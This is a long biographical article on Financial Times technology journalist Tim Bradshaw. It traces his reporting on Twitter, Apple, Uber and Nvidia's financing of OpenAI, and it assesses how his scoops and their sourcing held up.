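# Tim Bradshaw: a career reporting on technology for the Financial Times

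## From the trade press to global technology correspondent

Tim Bradshaw is a technology journalist at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. He has worked there since April 2008, first in London, then for six years in California, and from 2018 in London again. He covered Twitter, Facebook and Spotify when they were young companies, then Apple and Uber, and more recently the chips and data centres behind artificial intelligence (AI).

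He came to the FT from magazines. Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, described his early career when he changed posts in 2012. He took a history degree at the University of Durham, spent time at City University in London, interned at Elle, and then worked for nearly three years at Information Age, a business computing magazine for people deciding whether to buy software. There he wrote monthly features and analysis on enterprise IT, the systems that large organisations buy to run themselves. He concentrated on security, phone and messaging systems that run over the internet, and software as a service, where the customer rents a program online instead of installing it. He then covered technology and telecoms companies for Investors Chronicle, a magazine for private investors deciding whether to buy shares.

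### Digital media, 2008 to 2012

Bradshaw's first post at the FT was digital media correspondent, covering internet companies with enormous audiences and little income. The conference biography on SXSW London's *Tim Bradshaw* page highlights his coverage of Twitter's and Facebook's first attempts to make money and the rise of European start-ups such as Spotify, the music-streaming service.

Spotify is an example of the companies on this beat. By early 2011, according to The Independent's *The Business On... Daniel Ek, Founder, Spotify*, it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $1bn. Its latest accounts at the time, for 2009, showed a loss of nearly £17m on sales of just over £11m.

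Twitter had the same problem on a larger scale. It began selling advertising only in 2010. Its first product was the "promoted tweet", a message that advertisers paid to place at the top of search results. According to MIT Technology Review's *Twitter Reveals Business Model* (2010), users could reply to it or pass it on like any other tweet, but it was clearly labelled as advertising. The research firm eMarketer put Twitter's revenue for that year at $45m and forecast $150m for 2011, at a time when investors valued the company at almost $4bn. The obvious place to sell more advertising was the timeline, the stream of messages that people open Twitter to read, but advertising there would also annoy them most. Users had already reacted badly to one experiment, a bar that mixed paid-for and ordinary trending topics.

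In June 2011 Bradshaw reported that Twitter was considering putting promoted tweets in users' main timelines, attributing the plan to "three people familiar with the situation". Users might also see a tweet from a brand they followed high up in their stream, hours after the brand had posted it. Actionable Futurist's *How Twitter needs to walk a fine line with advertisers* (2011), by the consultant Andrew Grill, named Bradshaw as the story's author and quoted its central passage. The Next Web's *Twitter reportedly to begin placing ads directly into users' streams* (2011), a summary dated 23 June, listed other plans from the report, which were local deals to rival the discount site Groupon, fuller profile pages for brands, and a tool for scheduling tweets. Adam Bain, Twitter's head of revenue, was meeting potential clients at the Cannes Lions advertising festival that week.

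Grill assumed the scoop was right because he had not seen Twitter retract it. That was weak evidence, but stronger evidence soon followed. In an interview published on 26 July, Fortune's *Dick Costolo on how Twitter makes and might make money* (2011), Twitter's chief executive described a methodical plan to spread promoted tweets more widely, at a pace that would protect the user's experience. He said the number of advertisers had grown 600 per cent since the end of 2010, from a base in the low hundreds. The product launched two days later, according to The Next Web's *Twitter begins placing Promoted Tweets at the top of your timeline* (2011). Twitter announced on its blog that it would place promoted tweets at or near the top of the timelines of people who already followed the advertiser. Each would appear once, and a user could dismiss it with a click. Dell, Starbucks, Red Bull and HBO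 were among the first to try it.

Bradshaw had reported one element almost exactly right five weeks early, that a brand's tweet would be moved up the timelines of people who follow the brand. His broader point, that advertising would appear in the main timeline, came true in a restricted form, since users would see promoted tweets there only from accounts they followed. Los Angeles Times' *Twitter pushes 'Promoted Tweets' to top of users' timelines* (2011) stressed this restriction, after correcting a first version that wrongly said promoted tweets from non-profit groups would also reach people who did not follow them. Twitter's announcement did not mention the local deals or brand pages in Bradshaw's June report. The report wasn't necessarily wrong about these, because it described plans under consideration. Reports of this kind are hard to disprove, since a company may have considered a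 plan and then dropped it.

### San Francisco, and the 2018 reorganisation

In 2012 an FT spokesman confirmed to Talking Biz News that Bradshaw was moving to the San Francisco bureau. He became the paper's lead reporter on Apple there and also covered Uber, Airbnb, self-driving cars and virtual reality. According to another SXSW London biography, he also covered Snap and reported from Los Angeles. By 2018 his title was US technology correspondent, according to ResponseSource's *Financial Times boosts global technology coverage*.

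He came back as part of a larger change. Roush (2018), in *The FT is expanding its tech coverage*, reported that on 26 September 2018 the FT announced a new technology section for its website and app, with its own team of editors in London, to start on 1 October. Until then the newsroom had four main desks, for UK news, world news, companies and markets, and technology came under companies. Miller (2018), in *Why The Financial Times is going all-in on tech coverage*, wrote that under this arrangement big companies got attention while small ones tended to be overlooked. Technology became a fifth desk under Malcolm Moore, previously the UK news editor, who would commission and edit all of the technology coverage.

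Moore explained the thinking to Chris Roush of Talking Biz News in *What's behind the FT's expanded tech news coverage* (Roush, 2018). FT managers had visited other newsrooms, including the New York Times, BuzzFeed and Vox, and noticed that they were organised by topic, while the FT still followed the sections of a printed newspaper. Technology had also spread from Silicon Valley into other industries, and governments had begun to respond. Moore gave the example of a self-driving car, which is both a technology story and a car industry story. He wanted the desk to stand out by being global, by covering the point where technology meets government, and by using the FT's ties to finance. "We're a financial publication, so we will follow the money," he said. That financial focus fits what Bradshaw had been doing since the Twitter story, and arguably since Investors Chronicle.

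The desk was not huge. Moore counted five people in Silicon Valley, two in Brussels, and three reporters and a couple of editors in the UK, with others in Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo and India. The three in the UK presumably included Bradshaw, who had yet to arrive. InPublishing's *FT boosts global technology coverage with new editorial team* printed the full list of jobs, and the ones that bear on his later work are these:

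| Journalist | Base | Assignment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Bradshaw | London | Global technology correspondent: big stories from Silicon Valley, Europe and Asia |
| Richard Waters | US West Coast | Leading the reporters who cover Silicon Valley |
| Madhumita Murgia | London | AI, innovation and the effect of technology on society |
| Kathrin Hille | Taiwan | Supply chains and Asian technology stories |

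Bradshaw's broad brief let him take up a story in any of the three regions, usually alongside the colleague who covered it full time. Murgia covered AI, and the FT later appointed her to the new post of AI editor. According to Talking Biz News' *FT appoints Murgia as its artificial intelligence editor*, she would be lead correspondent on the subject and advise other reporters when it came up in their work. By then Murad Ahmed had replaced Moore, and he has directed the technology correspondents since 2022, according to London Tech Week's *Murad Ahmed* page. Bradshaw himself came to AI mainly through his reporting on chips, money and devices.

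His present title is less certain. Web Summit's *Tim Bradshaw* page in 2024 and SXSW London's in 2025 both listed him as global technology correspondent, but London Tech Week's *Tim Bradshaw* page, for an event in June 2026, has "Technology & Business Reporter". The paragraph below that title matches SXSW London's word for word, including the list of subjects he currently covers: chips, AI infrastructure (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models), video games and regulation. The FT may have changed his title in the meantime, or the conference may have used a looser one. Organisers probably get these biographies from the speaker or the employer, and the details are not precise. Web Summit credited him with 15 years of covering the industry, and SXSW London, a year later, with more than 20. "Global technology correspondent" is the safer description, since the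 FT itself announced it.

### Bylines and unnamed sources

A byline names a story's authors, and FT bylines often add the city each of them worked from. Moore told Miller that he wanted to link his technology reporters with specialists elsewhere in the paper, which naturally leads to shared bylines. A story about a phone maker's plans, for example, may need one person who knows its executives, another who knows the factories and a third who knows the investors, and all three are named. Outsiders can't tell from the byline who did what, since the first name might belong to the reporter who got the tip or to the one who wrote the draft. Credit for a shared story therefore belongs to everyone named on it, unless one of them has explained publicly who found what.

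Attribution also becomes less specific as other outlets repeat a story. Grill credited the Twitter scoop to Bradshaw, The Next Web credited it to the Financial Times, and by the day of the launch the Los Angeles Times said only that such moves had "been rumored to be in the works for a while". Syndication is different because the second outlet republishes the first one's text under license.

The bigger question about the Twitter story is who its three unnamed sources were. The reporter knows who an unnamed source is, but readers get only a description, and "familiar with the situation" is a broad one. It could cover a Twitter executive, an investor, or an advertising buyer who had sat through a sales pitch. Twitter's staff were in Cannes showing their plans to clients, so many people outside the company could have known about them. The Next Web quoted a stronger phrase from the FT's report,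 "people with direct knowledge", but that doesn't settle whether the sources worked for Twitter or what they stood to gain.

Readers have to rely on the newspaper's rules, and the FT's are unusually well documented because of the Leveson Inquiry, the British public inquiry into press conduct that followed the phone-hacking scandal. Lionel Barber, then the FT's editor, submitted the *Witness Statement of Lionel Barber* (2011) to the inquiry that September, three months after the Twitter story. He wrote that, as a general rule, every story needed at least two sources, whether or not they were on the record. The policy dated from 2004, when the FT drew up formal rules after the Jayson Blair plagiarism scandal at the New York Times. Barber thought double-sourcing was especially important for stories that might move markets or affect companies, as nearly everything Bradshaw writes might. The reporter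 was the first person responsible for a source's accuracy and integrity. News editors could question the reporter about the source, and at least one other person would review the copy, but Barber did not think the editor of a financial newspaper routinely needed to know sources' identities.

His written policy allowed exceptions, such as a minister speaking on condition of anonymity. Four months later, in testimony recorded in the Leveson Inquiry's transcript *Morning Hearing on 10 January 2012* (2012), he was stricter. He said no single-source story would get into the paper, however good it looked, and that he would rather have three sources than two, because a reporter with one source is open to manipulation. He also described a story the FT lost by following this rule. While he was in New York, someone he had known for ten years told him that Shell was about to revise its policy on oil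 reserves. The FT spent a day trying to find a second source, failed, and held the story. Shell announced the revision the next day, and its shares moved sharply.

Index on Censorship's *FT editor Lionel Barber appears at Leveson inquiry* reported that Barber told the inquiry anonymous sources in financial journalism were "problematic" and that the FT banned the phrase "it is understood that", which hides even the existence of a source. In Press Gazette's *When is off the record out of order?* (2005), an FT spokeswoman said that reporters using anonymous sources had to put any challenge or criticism to the company concerned and print its answer, even if it was "no comment".

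The Financial Times' published sourcing rule has since become narrower. The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021) gave a rule of thumb of at least two independent sources for each story. The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) sets a general rule of at least two sources for any story "containing contentious allegations", with exceptions only if the editor of the day approves them before publication. It no longer says the sources must be independent, so two people who heard the same thing from the same boss would meet the newer wording but not the older one. A story about a company's plans, which is the kind Bradshaw has often broken, may contain no allegation and so fall outside the newer rule. The FT may well hold its reporters to more than the published minimum, since in 2021 it also had a separate sourcing policy on its intranet, which outsiders cannot read.

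## Reporting on Apple and Silicon Valley from California, 2012 to 2018

Apple was harder to report on than Twitter, which had shown its advertising plans to clients. Apple rarely discusses products before it is ready to sell them, and employees who do so risk their jobs. But it can't develop a new kind of product entirely on its own. It buys small companies, whose founders and investors know about the sale. It hires specialists, whose old employers notice that they have left. Later it orders parts from suppliers, who have to prepare their factories months ahead. People outside Apple learn something at each step, and Bradshaw's best-known Apple stories from his San Francisco years were about acquisitions, hires, or both.

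### The headset

In January 2016 the FT reported that Apple had hired Doug Bowman, a computer science professor at Virginia Tech and a leading researcher in virtual reality (VR), which replaces the user's view with a computer-generated scene. Reisinger (2016) noted in *Apple Taps Leading Researcher in VR, AR Play* that Bowman's role was unspecified and that Apple had announced nothing.

A week later, on 29 January, Bradshaw published a fuller story under his own name, *Apple builds secret team to kick-start virtual reality effort* (2016). He reported that Apple had a secret unit of hundreds of people working on VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images to the user's view of the real world. It had been building prototype headsets for several months. Some staff had joined when Apple bought their companies, and others came from rivals such as Microsoft, which was developing the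 HoloLens headset. He attributed this to "people familiar with the initiative", without saying how many. He also disclosed that Apple had just bought Flyby Media, a start-up whose software lets a phone recognise its surroundings.

Apple confirmed the Flyby purchase but declined to comment on any VR work. It said that it buys smaller companies "from time to time" and generally doesn't discuss why. The story's details about the size of the team and the prototypes came from unnamed sources. Public evidence also suggested that Apple was interested in VR. MacRumors' *Apple Has Secret Team Working on Virtual Reality Headset* (2016) listed three other recent purchases in the field, Metaio, Faceshift and Emotient. Bradshaw mentioned Apple's job advertisements for engineers to write apps that worked with VR systems.

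Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, had told clients about such a team the previous August, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2015) in *3 signs Apple has entered the Twilight Zone of virtual reality*. Bradshaw added details about the scale of the effort, the prototypes and Flyby. *Apple Building Secret VR/AR Team, Prototyping Headsets*, published by the trade site UploadVR, said his report, if true, was the most substantive example yet of Apple's efforts.

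Bradshaw wrote that it was unclear when Apple planned to release a headset, or whether it would compete with simple phone-based viewers or with more ambitious devices like HoloLens. Apple might decide not to release one at all. It had built VR prototypes in the mid-2000s, under its co-founder Steve Jobs, and abandoned them because the technology wasn't ready. Jonathan Ive, its chief designer, had said the face was the "wrong place" for technology. Bradshaw added that the same imaging and positioning skills might be useful for Apple's secret car project, although his sources said the two projects were separate.

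Seven years later, in March 2023, he returned to the subject with Patrick McGee. They reported a price of around $3,000, a target of about a million sales in the first year, and an argument inside Apple. The operations team, under Jeff Williams, wanted to ship a first version resembling ski goggles, while the industrial designers wanted to wait until Apple could make lightweight AR glasses. Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with Williams. McGee and Bradshaw cited two people for Cook's decision, and two people familiar with Apple's planning for the sales target.

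John Gruber (2023), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, found the report interesting but "obviously incomplete". It described a dispute between designers and operations but left out the product marketing team and the AR and VR division itself, which had at least 1,000 people under Mike Rockwell. Gruber guessed that the FT had sources in the design team, or more likely people who had left it. He also rejected the premise that Cook was launching the headset to secure his legacy, since a high-profile failure would hurt Cook's reputation more than a success would help it. His complaint about the missing teams is stronger, because a story from inside a secretive company tends to give most weight to the departments whose people talked. Two sources from the same department could agree and still have missed most of the dispute.

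The 2016 and 2023 reports also differ slightly on when the project began. McGee and Bradshaw wrote that it began in early 2016, but Bradshaw had reported in January 2016 that prototypes were already several months old. Gruber wrote that Rockwell had been in charge for eight years, or since about 2015. Perhaps Apple experimented first and approved a product later.

Apple put the headset, the Vision Pro, on sale in the United States on 2 February 2024, eight years after Bradshaw's report on the secret team, at a starting price of $3,499 (Apple, 2024). *Vision Pro unter Ternus*, from the German Apple news site MacTechNews, reported that sales were far below expectations and that Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, had long doubted the product. Charlton (2026), in *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported*, summarised reports by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple had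 cut around 100 jobs in the headset group and then others across the company, including in security, audio and testing. By late September 2026 the next version was reportedly on "life support" (Velasco, 2026, *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes*).

The designers' case looks stronger now than in 2023. AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026) reported a forecast that Apple would sell smart glasses by the end of 2027, a year before a revised headset, though these may still fall well short of the AR glasses the designers wanted.

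### The car

A year before the headset story, and on similar evidence, Bradshaw and Andy Sharman reported on 13 February 2015 that Apple was recruiting automotive experts for a secret research laboratory. Climateer Investing's *Apple hiring automotive experts to work in secret research lab* (2015) reprinted much of their article. "Several people familiar with the company" told them that dozens of employees, led by experienced iPhone managers, were researching automotive products at a confidential site away from Apple's Cupertino campus. Ive's designers had been meeting car executives and engineers, and had tried to hire some of them. One recruit had run Mercedes-Benz's research centre in Silicon Valley.

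The laboratory's purpose was less clear. One person who had worked closely with Apple for years told the FT, "Three months ago I would have said it was CarPlay," a quote repeated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Apple on an auto hiring spree?* CarPlay is Apple's software for showing iPhone apps on a car's dashboard. The person added, "Today I think it's a car." This was an informed guess, based on the seniority and backgrounds of the people Apple was hiring. Kastrenakes noted at the time, in *Apple reportedly hiring car experts for secret project*, that the conclusion seemed to rest partly on the type of expert and not on knowledge of Apple's plans.

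According to 9to5Mac, Jungwirth, the executive Apple recruited from Mercedes, had joined its Mac team the previous September. 9to5Mac thought it was unclear whether that job was a cover for work on a car or whether Apple wanted him for computer systems that carmakers would install in their own vehicles.

Business Insider's *Apple is hiring 'experts in automotive technology and vehicle design'* also listed several signs of Apple's interest in cars from the same month as Bradshaw and Sharman's story. They included an unmarked minivan carrying cameras, which people had traced to Apple, and a report in The Mac Observer that Apple was seeking and hiring people from Tesla. The FT's story was more specific about the laboratory and who led it. It also gave reasons for doubt. Apple often investigated products it never released. A senior figure in the car industry said that drawing a car was far easier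 than making one, and that Apple "doesn't even manufacture".

Apple didn't settle the question for years. When Fortune asked Cook in February 2016 to put the rumours to rest, he replied, "Yeah, I'm probably not going to do that", according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook on Revealing Apple's Car Plans* (2016). In June 2017 he told Bloomberg that Apple was working on "autonomous systems" for cars, according to Reisinger (2017), in *Apple's Tim Cook Confirms Self-Driving Car Ambitions*. This confirmed the firmest part of the FT's story, that Apple had serious automotive work under way, but not that it was building a car. Reports by then suggested that the team had switched from making a vehicle to making the technology to drive one.

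Apple dropped its car project in February 2024, the month the Vision Pro went on sale, without having shown a car to the public. Gurman said on a Latitude Media podcast that it had made sense for Apple to try, given its strength in manufacturing, hardware, software and design. Nine years earlier, the FT's industry source had taken nearly the opposite view on manufacturing.

In early 2016 the two projects looked alike from outside. Apple had hired specialists for both, put both in secret units and said nothing about either. Only the headset became a product. Hiring and acquisitions show that a company is spending money on a problem, and what skills it thinks it lacks. They are poor evidence of what the product will be or when it will arrive, because a company can hire a few hundred people and still change its plans.

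Evidence from later in a product's development is better. Suppliers are useful sources because a large order for parts is expensive to cancel and usually comes after the company has settled on a design. Bradshaw's 2016 headset report included no such orders, and the device came out eight years later. His 2023 report with McGee included a price, a sales target and a planned marketing campaign, and Apple announced the product within three months.

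### Beats and McLaren

Reports about an acquisition itself are easier to check, because the deal either happens or doesn't, often within weeks. On 8 May 2014 Matthew Garrahan and Bradshaw reported that Apple was close to buying Beats Electronics, the headphone and music-streaming company founded by the producer Jimmy Iovine and the rapper Dr Dre, for $3.2bn. It would be Apple's largest purchase. People familiar with the negotiations told them that an announcement could come the following week but that the talks could still collapse. Apple and Beats declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and Recode soon corroborated the story, according to The Next Web's *Apple reportedly close to acquiring Beats Electronics for as much as $3.2b* (2014).

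Gruber thought the deal made no sense. He argued in his Daring Fireball post on the report (2014) that Apple could build its own expensive headphones and streaming service, that Beats' service reportedly had only 200,000 subscribers, and that Apple almost never sold anything under another brand. These were reasonable objections to the strategy, but they had little bearing on whether the talks were real. Apple announced on 28 May that it was buying Beats for $3bn, and it kept the brand.

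Garrahan and Bradshaw shared another byline on 21 September 2016, when they reported that Apple had approached McLaren Technology Group, the British supercar maker and Formula One team owner. Three people briefed on the negotiations told them that the companies had been talking for several months and that Apple might buy all of McLaren or take a stake in it. DW's *Apple in talks with McLaren* (2016) repeated their report that McLaren was likely to be valued at £1bn to £1.5bn, and noted that both companies had declined to comment to the FT.

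McLaren denied the story twice. A spokesman told Business Insider that there was no takeover or strategic investment and that the report was "completely untrue". In a narrower statement, carried in Reuters' *McLaren deny Apple takeover rumours* (2016), McLaren said that it "is not in discussion with Apple in respect of any potential investment" and that it regularly had confidential conversations with many parties. The present tense left open the possibility that talks had taken place and ended. Daring Fireball (2016) quoted Bradshaw's reply: "Obviously we stand by our story despite McLaren's statement." SiliconANGLE's *McLaren denies reports it's in acquisition talks with Apple* (2016) pointed out that The New York Times had its own account of the talks from two people briefed on them.

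Two months later Mike Flewitt, the chief executive of McLaren Automotive, told Reuters that Apple's people had toured the company and each side had described its work. He said the discussions had "never matured to a definitive proposition" and there had been no bid. MacRumors' *McLaren Confirms Talks With Apple, But They 'Never Matured to Definitive Proposition'* (2016) concluded that the original reports were accurate. AppleInsider thought the same remarks seemed to refute them.

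Both readings go too far. Flewitt confirmed contact between the companies, which makes "completely untrue" hard to defend. He did not confirm that Apple had proposed a takeover, although the FT had reported in its headline that Apple was "in talks" on one. But he ran the carmaking subsidiary, and the FT had reported an approach to its parent. He also couldn't know everything Apple's executives had considered among themselves. According to BrainStation's *No, Apple Is Not Buying McLaren*, he also said that McLaren was not interested in selling and that only an investment would have been possible. The New York Times and Bloomberg had already thought an investment more likely than a takeover. The FT's claim about a takeover remains unproven, and will probably stay so because no deal followed.

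### Uber

Uber, the ride-hailing company, was easier to approach because its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, liked to talk. In Bradshaw's 2014 profile of him, which the blog Afflictor excerpted, Kalanick said that Uber was honest "to the point of being brutally honest" and called himself "a natural born trust-buster" out to break the taxi cartel. Bradshaw added drily that not many people would call him that. Critics more often saw him as an ultra-capitalist, partly because Uber's surge pricing doubled or tripled fares at busy times.

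The profile also explained the legal problem at the centre of Uber's business. The company called itself a marketplace, owned no cars and employed no drivers, and since 2012 it had let ordinary car owners carry passengers. Taxi drivers and their unions argued that it lacked proper insurance and didn't check drivers thoroughly enough. Uber called its insurance "best in class", but Bradshaw also reported a lawsuit from the parents of a six-year-old girl who had died in an incident involving an Uber driver in San Francisco on New Year's Eve. Uber denied responsibility because the driver had no passenger at the time, which meant that its insurance did not apply. Pedestrians could therefore be left without that cover if a driver hit them between rides.

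Unlike a story about a secret laboratory, an interview like this lets readers know who is speaking and what he wants, but the subject chooses what to reveal, and the reporter has to supply the evidence against him. MoneyWeek's *Why Travis Kalanick is on a mission to smash the taxi cartel* repeated the "trust-buster" line in its own portrait of Kalanick and reported that his acquaintances either admired him or disliked him intensely. Kalanick stepped down on 21 June 2017, according to Success' *Travis Kalanick* (2017).

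In those years Bradshaw also covered the home-rental company Airbnb, Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, and, according to a SXSW London biography, electric scooters. Uber and Airbnb were private throughout his time in California, and Snap was private until 2017. While private, they did not have to publish regular accounts as Apple did, so reporters learned about their finances mostly from founders, investors and leaked documents.

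## How AI entered his reporting through chips, money and devices

After returning to London in 2018, Bradshaw covered almost any kind of technology company. In 2021 and 2022 his subjects included start-ups that promised to deliver groceries within minutes. In November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that started the current AI boom. The next year Bradshaw covered the share listing of Arm, a British chip designer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In 2024 he interviewed Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, and Hock Tan, who runs the American chipmaker Broadcom.

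Bradshaw's subjects changed, but these stories are weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. Arm's designs were in nearly every smartphone long before ChatGPT, and the FT would have treated the company's listing as a big story in any year.

He had also reported on AI chips well before the boom. In Saragosa's *The graphics chip powering AI technology* (2017), an episode of the FT's Tech Tonic podcast, he interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, about the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Nvidia had pioneered the GPU in the 1990s, and by 2017 people were using it for virtual reality and for machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Bradshaw was then covering virtual reality from San Francisco, so Nvidia already fell within his beat. Six years later, when far more people wanted to know about the chip, he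 shared a byline with Waters on *How Nvidia created the chip powering the generative AI boom* (2023).

In 2024 Bradshaw was the sole author of a story about rivals' attempts to break Nvidia's hold on software. Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. Developers who have written programs for CUDA may have to rewrite them to use another company's chips, so a rival needs more than a faster chip to win them over. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later cited this story in a report, along with a 2025 story by Cheng Leng, Zijing Wu and Bradshaw about China banning its technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The report also cited articles by other FT reporters on Intel and memory chips. The citations show that the OECD found the paper's chip coverage useful, but they are little evidence of how it regarded Bradshaw's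 work in particular.

His event biographies changed later than his stories did. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, Web Summit's biography named Apple, Uber and SoftBank but did not mention AI. A year later, SXSW London's biography put chips and AI infrastructure first among his current subjects. The gap may mean little, because these biographies are imprecise. AI was plainly a regular subject for him by 2023 and a leading one by 2025, though it would go too far to call it central from the time ChatGPT appeared. He also kept up other interests. According to London Tech Week, he was due to interview Tom Hale of Oura, which makes wearable devices, on stage in June 2026.

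The FT's main reporter on AI itself was Murgia, its AI editor, who has written about the subject for Wired and the FT for more than a decade, according to Pan Macmillan's *Madhumita Murgia*. Bradshaw wrote more about the companies that sold AI equipment and about who was paying for it.

### Nvidia's $100bn

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it had signed a letter of intent with OpenAI, which the two companies had yet to turn into a contract. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres using Nvidia's systems. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use, beginning in the second half of 2026. Bradshaw analysed the plan for the FT that month with George Hammond and Stephen Morris.

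The plan looked to many investors like circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10bn for shares in an AI company, which then spends $7bn of the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $7bn of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid anything.

Nvidia's profit margin was about 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). At that margin, the chips in the example would cost $1.75bn to make. The chipmaker has then spent $11.75bn and received $7bn, so it has $4.75bn less cash but owns $10bn of shares. That is a good trade if the AI company earns enough from its own customers to keep buying chips. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses orders at the same time as its shares in the AI company lose their value.

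Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities compared the deal to parents co-signing a first mortgage and called it "bubble-like", according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025). Goldberg was hardly neutral, since he had the lowest price target for Nvidia's shares of any analyst Bloomberg tracked. But the worry had a precedent in the 1990s, when Cisco, which makes networking equipment, lent money to telecoms companies so that they could keep building. They built too much, and Cisco's shares did poorly for years after the dotcom crash.

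Nvidia told the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of Nvidia products. The investment could still help OpenAI buy them, because spending Nvidia's cash on buildings and power would leave OpenAI more of its other cash for chips. OpenAI was also getting its Nvidia chips indirectly, through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

Max Kettner, a strategist at the bank HSBC, saw no problem. He told Axios that companies invest in one another all the time and that Nvidia could simply stop if the spending went too far. But stopping would not recover the money Nvidia had already invested, and it would lose sales. The disagreement is therefore about whether OpenAI's customers will eventually pay for all this equipment, which nobody could know in September 2025.

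Nvidia later estimated that each gigawatt would take $50bn to $60bn of total spending, so the planned 10 gigawatts would cost $500bn to $600bn. Nvidia's $100bn would have covered a fifth of that at most, far too little to account for all the demand. OpenAI would have needed to find the rest from lenders, other investors and its own revenue, though Nvidia's investment might have persuaded others to lend.

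Acton, Bradshaw and Cornish's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang became AI's global salesman* (2025) described a smaller version of the same pattern. The article, which The Straits Times published on 6 October, opened at a party that Huang gave in London on 18 September, four days before the OpenAI announcement. Huang pledged £2bn for British AI start-ups and told eight companies in the audience, one by one, that he would invest in their next funding rounds. One guest called the event "totally unhinged". Nvidia also planned to put £500m into Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power, in a deal that included selling it hundreds of thousands of chips. Nscale, founded in 2024, was already valued at $3bn, largely because of Nvidia's support. The reporters wrote that Britain's AI plans now depended on Nvidia for both chips and cash.

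### What became of the plan

Nvidia's shares rose 4 per cent on the September announcement, but the companies never signed the contract. On 2 December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference that they "still haven't completed a definitive agreement", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*. Analysts had estimated that the deal might bring Nvidia up to $500bn in revenue, but Kress said Nvidia had left the deal out of its sales outlook. This suggests that the company was more cautious than its investors.

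At the end of January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's $100bn plan to invest in OpenAI had stalled because some people inside Nvidia had doubts about it. Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI and promised a "huge" investment, probably Nvidia's largest ever, according to Blanchard (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Huang denies he is unhappy with OpenAI*. Two days later Wu and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*, reported that Huang now said Nvidia had never committed to the $100bn. This was technically true, since Nvidia had announced only that it "intends to invest up to" that amount. But Huang had also called the partnership the biggest AI infrastructure project in history, so investors understandably took it seriously.

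In February the FT reported that the two companies had dropped the unfinished plan and that Nvidia would instead buy $30bn of shares in OpenAI's next funding round. The round might raise more than $100bn and value OpenAI at about $730bn before the new money. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) credited the newspaper without naming the reporters, so the scoop can't be attributed to Bradshaw. On 4 March Huang said that investing $100bn was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI planned to go public and Nvidia might not get another chance to invest before then. Nvidia had already contributed its $30bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

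The new arrangement was simpler and somewhat less circular. Nvidia no longer planned to pay out money as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems, although OpenAI still needed large numbers of its chips.

The worry returned in a different form in July 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia was considering a $250bn guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 per cent during the day. Axios also noted a sharp rise in the price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against Nvidia failing to repay its bonds. The companies signed a smaller deal on 17 August. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, put the guarantee at up to $105bn.

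Under the deal, OpenAI will lease the site for up to 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. Nvidia will support some of the lease and power payments, and will guarantee the value of parts of the finished data centre if OpenAI defaults. It is also investing $1.5bn in SB Energy and will be the only chip supplier for the first phase. SB Energy can borrow more cheaply with Nvidia's backing than it could on OpenAI's credit alone.

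Unlike a share purchase, a guarantee may never require Nvidia to pay. If it does, one of Nvidia's largest customers will be in trouble at the same time. Nvidia would then suffer the same double loss as in the example above, but it would pay at the end instead of the start.

In August Nvidia joined six financial institutions in setting up ways to finance AI data centres, which it hopes will draw more than $500bn from outside investors over time. Nvidia described this as a response to concern about circular financing, since the institutions will judge each customer's demand and cash flow for themselves. Independent lenders would be a useful check on whether the demand is real, but less so where Nvidia has promised to cover part of any loss, as it has in Ohio.

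Doubts about the size and firmness of the September 2025 plan were justified. It is still unclear whether circular financing has inflated the AI boom. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) warned of a domino effect if the boom ends. The Ohio site won't have its first 800 megawatts until 2028.

### The OpenAI device

Bradshaw's reporting on Apple also led him to AI. In September 2023 Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, was discussing an AI device with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Information, a technology news site, reported the story first, as Confino (2023) noted on 27 September. The FT followed a day later with a report by Matthew Garrahan, Bradshaw, Murgia and Kana Inagaki (*Is Jony Ive still designing an AI device with Sam Altman?*, 2023). They added that Altman and Ive were in talks to raise $1bn from SoftBank to create what The National (2023), repeating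 the FT's report, called the "iPhone of artificial intelligence".

The project was real, but its financing changed. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, Ive's hardware company, for $6.5bn. As with Apple and McLaren, the FT had reported talks, not a finished deal.

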